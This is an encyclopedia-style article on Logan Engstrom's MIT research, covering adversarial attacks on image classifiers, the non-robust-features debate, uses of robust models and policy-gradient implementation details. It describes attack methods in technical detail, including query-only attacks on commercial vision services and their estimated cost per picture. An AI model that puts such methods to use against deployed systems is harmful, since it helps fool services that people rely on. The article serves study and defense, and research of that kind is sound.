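# Logan Engstrom's research on adversarial robustness and data attribution

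## Attacks on image classifiers and on a claimed defense, 2017–2018

Logan Engstrom is a machine-learning researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how reliable trained models are. His early papers showed that small, deliberate changes to a picture make image classifiers fail, and traced the failures to patterns in the training data that predict the label but are easily disrupted by such changes. His later papers estimate how a model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data.

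Engstrom earned his undergraduate degree in computer science at MIT, where he belonged to the student research group LabSix. He stayed for a master's degree, with the thesis *Understanding the landscape of adversarial robustness* (2019), and then for a doctorate. Aleksander Mądry, who leads an MIT group on robust and reliable machine learning, advised his master's and doctoral work. Engstrom's directory page at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, listed him as a graduate student in Mądry's group in November 2019 and still did on 4 December 2025. On his undated homepage, Engstrom calls himself a final-year doctoral student with a Google PhD Fellowship.

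Nearly all of the papers are joint work. Engstrom is listed as one of several equal contributors on each of the six he selects for his homepage, so the positions in them are shared. He appears to have made no public statement on AI risk. The closest is a fellow's profile from the MIT School of Engineering, *Logan Engstrom*, which mentions an interest in "making AI more human aligned" without elaborating.

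### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. In this work the classifier is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a labelled picture. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and large when the probability is low. The gradient of the loss describes how fast the loss changes as each parameter or pixel value changes. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls, while an attacker uses it to adjust the pixels so that the loss rises.

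Most of the experiments used two public collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its pictures are 32 pixels on a side. ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. A third collection, MNIST, contains handwritten digits and is much easier to classify.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Most researchers limit the size of the change with a norm. An ℓ∞ bound limits the change in each pixel value to some ε, while an ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves the image back inside the bound if the step took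 it outside.

The best-known defense comes from Mądry's group. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here x is a picture with label y from the data D, L is the loss, and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to x that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the loss low despite such changes. In practice, the developer runs an attack on each batch of training pictures and trains on the results. The resulting robust model is judged by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. Standard accuracy is the same share on unmodified inputs. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy,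 since a better attack might cause more errors.

In the thesis, Engstrom called the usual assumptions about attackers unrealistic. These assumptions are that an attacker can make only small pixel changes, but knows everything about the model and controls the exact input it receives. The papers of 2017 and 2018 drop these assumptions one by one. The networks attacked, chiefly Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, are now old, and the success rates are of historical interest.

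### An object that fools a classifier from many angles

Early attacks worked on one fixed array of pixels. To get the label "rifle", an attacker searched within the bound for the picture that maximized the probability of "rifle" and fed it straight into the network. Printing, tilting and photographing the picture gave the network a different array that the attacker had not optimized, and the effect often disappeared. The title of a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues on self-driving cars began "No need to worry about adversarial examples".

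Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the change of viewpoint inside the optimization. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, for instance random rotations, rescalings and changes of brightness, and looks for a single x′ that works on average over all of them:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\rVert_2\Big]$$

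The first term rewards a high probability for the target label y* after the transformation, the second penalizes visible change, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The penalty uses LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches perceived difference. It compares the pictures after transformation because that is how a camera or a person sees them. Since the expectation cannot be computed exactly, each step of the search draws a new sample of transformations, averages the gradients through them and moves x′ a little along the average.

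For a 3D object, x is the colour pattern on the surface and t renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface pixels plus a constant, so the rendering has the form Mx + b and its gradient is simple. The authors recomputed M and b for every new pose. For printed objects, T also included camera noise, lighting and the 3D printer's colour errors.

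On 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures, each altered towards a random target label, the classifier gave the target label under 96.4% of random transformations. The transformations alone caused some errors, since the classifier labelled the unaltered pictures correctly under only 70% of them. For 200 simulated pairings of a 3D model and a target, the average was 83.4%, with some pairings far below that. The researchers then printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and got it right in 2. For the baseball, whose target was "espresso", the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10. No photograph of an unaltered print of either object fooled the network.

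Two objects tested on one network prove that such adversarial objects exist, but they are too small a sample to show how often the attack would work in general. The researchers had full access to the network's gradients and chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects. A wider range of transformations also required a larger and sometimes noticeable change to the surface. The existence of such objects was still enough to undermine defenses that transform the input at random before classifying it, because an attacker can include the same transformations in T. Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke several published defenses this way in 2018.

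### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), first titled "A Rotation and a Translation Suffice", tested a simpler attack than the turtle, whose pattern took careful optimization. The attacker could only rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction. Because the attacker chooses only three numbers, exhaustive search takes little computation. The researchers tried 775 combinations, using 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, and counted the attack on a picture as successful if any combination produced a wrong label.

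| Accuracy of the model | Unmodified | One random transformation | Worst of 10 random | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

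The column for a single random transformation is perhaps more worrying, because it involves no attacker. Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard had already noticed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The later paper added a thorough search and evidence that an attack takes little effort.

Adversarial training against pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST the adversarially trained model did much worse than the ordinary one. The lack of protection is unsurprising, because a picture turned by ten degrees looks the same to a person but has new values in a large share of its pixels. It therefore lies far outside the small ε-ball in which adversarial training looks for its worst cases. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts produced accuracy losses that roughly added up.

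Gradient search also worked poorly as an attack here. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps over angle and shift left the standard model at 62.7% accuracy, while ten random guesses brought it down to 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as a function of angle and shift, and a gradient search gets stuck on one of them.

Cropping alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. When a black border kept the whole rotated or shifted picture in view, the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Random rotations and shifts during training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 58.9%, but had almost no effect on ImageNet (32.9%). Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture, then taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies at test time, raised accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, though the ImageNet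 result was still twenty points below standard accuracy.

### Attacks through queries alone

An outsider attacking a commercial service can only submit pictures and read the answers, so they cannot compute gradients. Researchers call this the black-box setting. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value in turn and watching the output. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, each estimate takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many estimates.

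Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. Their method adds a random noise pattern δᵢ to the picture, subtracts the same pattern from it, and queries the classifier on both versions. If the target label becomes more probable in one direction, that direction gets more weight:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i)$$

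F is the probability of the target label, and σ is the size of the noise. With n = 50 the estimate is rough, but its direction is accurate enough for projected gradient descent to work. The technique, called natural evolution strategies, was already known from other optimization problems.

Engstrom and his co-authors tested the attack with ε = 0.05 and random target labels, giving it less information from the classifier in each setting. With the full list of probabilities, 99.2% of attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, the target label would normally not appear, so the attack started from a picture of the target class and moved it step by step towards the original while keeping the target label on top. This succeeded in 93.6% of cases, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the classifier returned no scores,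 the attack measured how often it still returned the target label under small random noise and used that rate as a substitute score. This succeeded for 90% of a smaller sample of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, then charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, an attack costs about $28 per picture in the easiest case and about $6,500 in the hardest, so the price offers some protection, but not reliable protection. Engstrom and his coauthors also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a public labelling service that returned a varying number of labels with scores of unclear meaning. They got it to label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single example, and it used twice the ε of the ImageNet tests.

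Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, asked whether an attacker could succeed with fewer queries. They first proved that the noise method is nearly equivalent to least squares, a classical estimation method that is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But an attacker does have some prior knowledge, because gradients at successive steps of an attack resemble each other, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate a single value for each square tile, which divides the number of unknowns by the tile's area.

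The attack uses both facts with a method borrowed from bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly and learns only the result of the choice made. It keeps a running guess of the gradient, with one entry per tile. In each round it shifts the guess slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, makes one query for each, and moves the guess towards the better of the two. Then it changes the picture a little along the guess and carries the guess over to the next round.

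The new method lowered the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with a cap of 10,000 queries each. Under an ℓ2 bound, the average fell from 2,938 to 1,858 and the failure rate from 34.4% to 15.5%. These averages cover only successful attacks, so succeeding on harder pictures tends to raise a method's average. On the pictures that the older method could solve, the new one averaged 703 queries under ℓ∞ and 999 under ℓ2, about 2.5 and 2.9 times fewer. The paper's text gives the second ratio as five, which does not match its table. Carrying the guess over without using the tiles halved the ℓ∞ failure rate but left the average at 1,781 queries. These counts are not directly comparable with the earlier paper's 11,550, because each attack there had to produce a particular wrong label, which is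 harder.

### The test of Adversarial Logit Pairing

By 2018 researchers had broken most published defenses, and adversarial training was the main exception. Whether it would work on ImageNet was an open question. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried it at that scale with a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures and got a robust accuracy of only 3.9% at ε = 16/255. Their own proposal concerned the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. To the training loss J they added a penalty for any difference between the logits f of a picture x and those of its adversarial version x̃:

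$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),f(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

Here m is the number of pictures in a batch, λ is the weight of the penalty, and L is now a distance between logits. The penalty was meant to teach the network that x̃ is the same picture as x, not just another picture of the same class. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defense, using targeted attacks of at most ten steps.

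In July 2018, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran targeted attacks on the ImageNet model that the Google authors had released, using more steps than the released code's default of 20. At the same ε, 100 steps were enough to cut accuracy sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, the model classified only 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attacks, it classified 0.1% correctly.

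Plots of the loss around test images suggested why short attacks had failed. Around some images, the defended network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so attacks raised the loss more slowly and short ones ended before they succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the training objective, which, as they read it, applied the classification loss to clean images instead of the worst-case perturbed images that the min-max problem requires. The adversarial images used in training also came from targeted attacks, so they were not necessarily the ones that raised the loss most.

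The defense's developers acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but only casts doubt on the published 27.9%.

In October, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) published a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that the July test had covered a single model, trained on clean examples, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended logit pairing together with adversarial training. They varied the attack's step size, number of steps and random starting point. Accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for another released model, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet. Two variants of the defense that need less computation, because they never generate adversarial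 examples in training, ended at 5% or less on every dataset.

Logit pairing still appeared to add some robustness when combined with adversarial training. When half of the training examples were adversarial, it raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% on the small ImageNet and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. When all of them were adversarial, it raised robust accuracy on the small ImageNet by 0.2 points and lowered standard accuracy there by 4.2 points. On MNIST, it lowered robust accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real or whether the distorted loss surface was still preventing their strongest attack from finding adversarial examples.

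## Adversarial examples explained by features in the data, 2018–2021

Adversarial training held up better than logit pairing, but robust models are less accurate on unmodified pictures, as the CIFAR-10 models in the rotation experiments were. This seems odd because training on worst-case pictures is a kind of data augmentation, which usually improves accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, including Engstrom, found that adversarial training did improve accuracy when training pictures were scarce, mainly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. They then constructed an artificial problem in which robust models remain less accurate no matter how much training data they have.

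### The accuracy trade-off

In this problem the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first number is a fairly reliable feature that matches the label in, say, 95% of cases. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a mean that depends slightly on the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time.

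An attacker who can change every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the averaging rule wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift of that size barely changes x₁, which is always +1 or −1.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

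This happens because the attack makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class, so a classifier can be right only by following x₁ instead of them. In unmodified data, x₁ and the weak features usually conflict only when x₁ is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases, and following x₁ in those cases lowers standard accuracy. Under attack, they conflict in 95% of cases. Each percentage point of standard accuracy below 100% therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

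The theorem holds for a distribution that the researchers designed, so it does not show how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that a classifier both accurate and robust may exist for real photographs, since people seem to come close to being both.

Later results suggest that much of the early loss in accuracy was avoidable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed set of strong attacks called AutoAttack, lists the 2018 model from Mądry's group at 87.14% standard and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. The leading model, a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% and 73.71%. The leaderboard is undated, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked this model first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading model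 has only 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported a model trained on a much larger set of images, with robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous record.

Robust models still usually have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% standard accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model (99.5%). Comparisons with the best ordinary model exaggerate the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model may also have a better architecture. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category, the average gap was 12.0 points to the best ordinary model and 7.6 to one with the same or a similar architecture. Only two robust models in the whole comparison beat their ordinary counterparts,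 each by about 0.4 points.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain something like the weak features of the artificial problem. They attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people cannot see. Most researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flaws of the network, caused by overfitting or by the very large number of pixels.

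Their definitions assume two labels, y = ±1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. How furry a picture looks would be one example. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if it stays correlated when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

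$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, since any useful feature lowers the loss.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so the researchers used trained networks to separate them. To make a "robustified" training set, they took each picture x, chose an unrelated starting picture at random, and altered its pixels by gradient descent until a robust model responded to it as it did to x:

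$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Here g gives the activations in the network's last layer before the output. The altered picture x_r has the same label as x. The features that the robust model uses therefore stay linked to the label, while everything else comes from a picture unrelated to the label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good standard accuracy and some robust accuracy on the original test set. When an ordinary model supplied g, the new network had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness. The procedure needs a robust model to begin with, so it is not a shortcut to a defense, but the results suggest that ordinary training can produce some robustness if the data lacks fragile patterns.

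The second experiment went the other way and kept only the non-robust features. The researchers took a picture x, chose a target label t, and ran a small targeted attack against an ordinary model:

$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x',t)$$

They stored the result with the label t. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "frog". They made one version with random targets and another in which all pictures of one class receive the same wrong label. Then they trained new networks on each version and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Restricted ImageNet, the other collection in the table, merges many ImageNet labels into a few broad classes.

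| Training set | CIFAR-10 (2019) | Restricted ImageNet (2019) | CIFAR-10 (2026 replication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Attacked pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Attacked pictures, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed targets gave the lower score, but they are the harder test. With random targets, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label, so it should neither help nor hurt. With fixed targets, it perfectly predicts the training label, which is always wrong. If all dogs are labeled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call every dog in the test set a frog. An accuracy of 43.7% is possible only if the network also learned the invisible pattern for "dog" from other pictures and often relied on it over the visible one.

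The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features affects all of these networks. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just five architectures.

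The paper also works out exactly a case in which two classes form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to directions in which the data varies little, so a short step in such a direction can change the score a lot. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 bound leaves the learned mean unchanged but pushes the learned covariance towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. On this account, adversarial examples arise because the measure of distance that suits the data differs from the one people chose to define a small change.

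### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper and replies to them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack had added faint traces of robust features to the pictures. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features may account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compared the number with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) With fixed targets, the classifier reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had built the fixed-target set partly to rule out such leakage.

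Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards the target label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these pictures, the new network got 2.5% of the test set right, compared with 23.7% for the usual attack. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing flaws in networks will not be enough. They also pointed out that, as their account of transfer predicts, Nakkiran's examples neither transferred nor worked as training data for a new network.

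The reply seems right about the main claim, but it also includes the claim that networks trained on the fixed-target pictures rely more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's results with the usual attack support this under an ℓ2 bound but not under an ℓ∞ bound. With the ℓ2 bound, the network gave the true label in 33.2% of cases and the label expected if it relied on the visible patterns in 27.3%. With the ℓ∞ bound, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

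The definitions are weaker than the experiments. Nakkiran called them vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function with the same values on all real data. In a second comment, Goh made a "useful, non-robust" feature by adding a fragile, useless term to a robust one. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such cases. But if the networks' features were of that type, the attack would have reversed only the useless term, and the fixed-target experiment would have failed.

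In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that networks can also learn from a model's mistakes on unaltered pictures, and described the fixed-target result as a special case. Engstrom and his coauthors agreed about the mechanism. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the error reflects the fact that frogs often appear on green backgrounds, and a new network trained on the mislabeled picture can learn that association.

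Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the features are useful outside ordinary supervised training. They trained networks with supervision and with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise from a picture. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

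Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the 2019 explanation of transfer, but it is weaker evidence against the features themselves, because by definition they need only correlate with the label. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its label, and a method that never uses labels can be expected to learn that content.

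Li and colleagues' more damaging finding was that networks trained on robustified pictures had only about 12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Crawford and colleagues got similar results with a different attack. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues took their result as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Crawford and colleagues disagreed, because they found that most successful attacks at 8/255 still worked by changing useful features. They concluded that the robustified pictures had contained non-robust features all along.

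To distinguish the two kinds of adversarial example, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. If an attack on the original network barely changes the copies' average output, they count the example as a bug, meaning a flaw specific to that network. If the output changes about as much as it does between real pictures of the two classes, the attack has altered features that all the copies use. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Both sides of the 2019 debate were therefore describing something real, and which kind is common depends on the strength of the attack. The method assumes that whatever the copies share comes from the data, but copies of one architecture could also share a flaw.

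That possibility matters for a rival explanation, superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons, so many concepts share neurons and interfere slightly with one another. An attacker can make many small changes whose interference adds up. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to attack as superposition appeared. On this view, adversarial examples are bugs after all, and they persist in larger networks because sharing neurons is efficient. The fixed-target experiment is hard to explain this way, because training on interference from one network should not help another network classify real pictures. A defender of superposition could answer that networks trained on the same data arrange their concepts in similar ways, so the interference would carry over from one network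 to another.

### Explanations that are faithful and readable

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that interpretability research, which studies how trained models reach their outputs, cannot produce explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models rely on non-robust features. If a classifier labels a picture partly because of patterns that people cannot perceive, an explanation in terms of ears and tails is readable but leaves out some of what determined the label. They objected that many explanation methods hide features the model uses by favouring smooth, natural-looking results. Fixing the problem would require steering the model during training towards features that people recognize.

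The premise has good support for image classifiers. The conclusion also requires that people cannot learn to interpret the patterns, which is less certain. The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) examines whether the features are real aspects of the world. It cites experiments in which people shown certain adversarial images agreed with the machine's labels at rates well above chance.

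Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, disagreed about whether adversarial examples are features or bugs. Some called them definitively features. If so, tools for inspecting a network will find patterns that predict well but mean nothing to the person inspecting it. Others thought that the work on superposition, in which a network's representations of concepts overlap, favoured bugs. In that case, separating the concepts might make a network both easier to understand and harder to fool.

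### What robust models were good for

If robust models rely less on patterns people can't see, their gradients and internal activations should correspond more closely to what people do see. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel looks like noise for ordinary models, but follows edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and co-authors altered one picture until a network's internal activations matched those for another. The altered picture looked like the second one when the network was robust, but not when it was an ordinary network, even though the activations matched in both cases.

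The resemblance to human vision has limits. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images made with a given classifier, that classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' chance-level result is unsurprising, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so their average agreement with people has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

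The gradients of robust models follow visible features, so they can also be used to generate and edit images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), the MIT group started from a rough image and changed its pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. A single classifier could generate pictures, fill in missing parts and sharpen blurred images without a separate generative model. Reiichiro Nakano reported in the *Distill* discussion that robust models were also better than non-robust ones at redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting, although they hadn't been trained to do it.

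Salman, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested a more practical benefit of robustness in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further for another task. Robust networks were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet, but often more accurate on the new task.

*Unadversarial Examples* (2020), by several of the same researchers, put the sensitivity of ordinary classifiers to practical use. The method resembles the one behind the turtle, but it searches for a surface pattern that makes an object easier to recognize, not harder. Vision models identified objects with these patterns more easily in simulated fog and snow, and printed patterns also helped with physical objects. The method suits cases in which the same people control the object and the camera system, as with a landing pad for drones.

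Many of these experiments used "robustness", a software library that Engstrom, Ilyas, Salman, Santurkar and Tsipras released in 2019. It lets researchers train ordinary and robust models, attack them and edit images with the same code. The library's CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-50, has 87.03% standard accuracy and 49.25% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its robust accuracy is five percentage points higher than that of the group's larger 2018 network. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* still cited the library in November 2026.

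## Tracing results to code, benchmarks and training examples, 2018–2023

The test of Adversarial Logit Pairing had shown how much a published score can depend on a detail such as the number of attack steps. From 2018 on, Engstrom and the same MIT colleagues looked for similar dependence, first on the code of reinforcement-learning programs, then on the ImageNet test set, and finally on individual training examples.

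### Reinforcement learning: the method or the code

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Policy-gradient methods train a neural network, called the policy, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They repeatedly estimate the gradient of the expected reward and take a step along it. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits how far the action probabilities may move in one step. Its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), replaces this computationally demanding limit with a clipping rule that removes any benefit from pushing the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

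In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked whether deep policy gradient algorithms work for the reasons their theory gives. The agents had to learn to make simulated bodies walk or hop. Each update relied on a gradient estimated from about 2,000 recorded situation-action pairs. The researchers treated an estimate from ten million pairs as the true gradient and found that the usual estimates matched its direction poorly. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The match got worse on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving.

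The algorithms also train a second network, called a value network, to predict future reward, because subtracting a good prediction makes the gradient estimate less noisy. On one walking task, the value network fitted its training targets well but missed the true values by about 50%. The targets are partly made of the network's own earlier predictions, so fitting them doesn't ensure that it predicts the true values accurately. Even so, agents trained without these predictions earned just over a tenth as much reward.

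A third mismatch was between the reward and the substitute for it that both algorithms maximize. Early in training, the two rose and fell together, but later, steps that raised the substitute often lowered the reward. Far larger samples mostly fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers had credited the clipping rule for PPO's advantage over TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the standard PPO code also contained nine changes that the original paper barely described or left out. These included rescaling rewards, normalizing observations, starting from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowering the learning rate during training. Any policy-gradient method can use such changes, so they removed them from PPO and added them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents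 for each score.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code-level changes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level changes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with code-level changes but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

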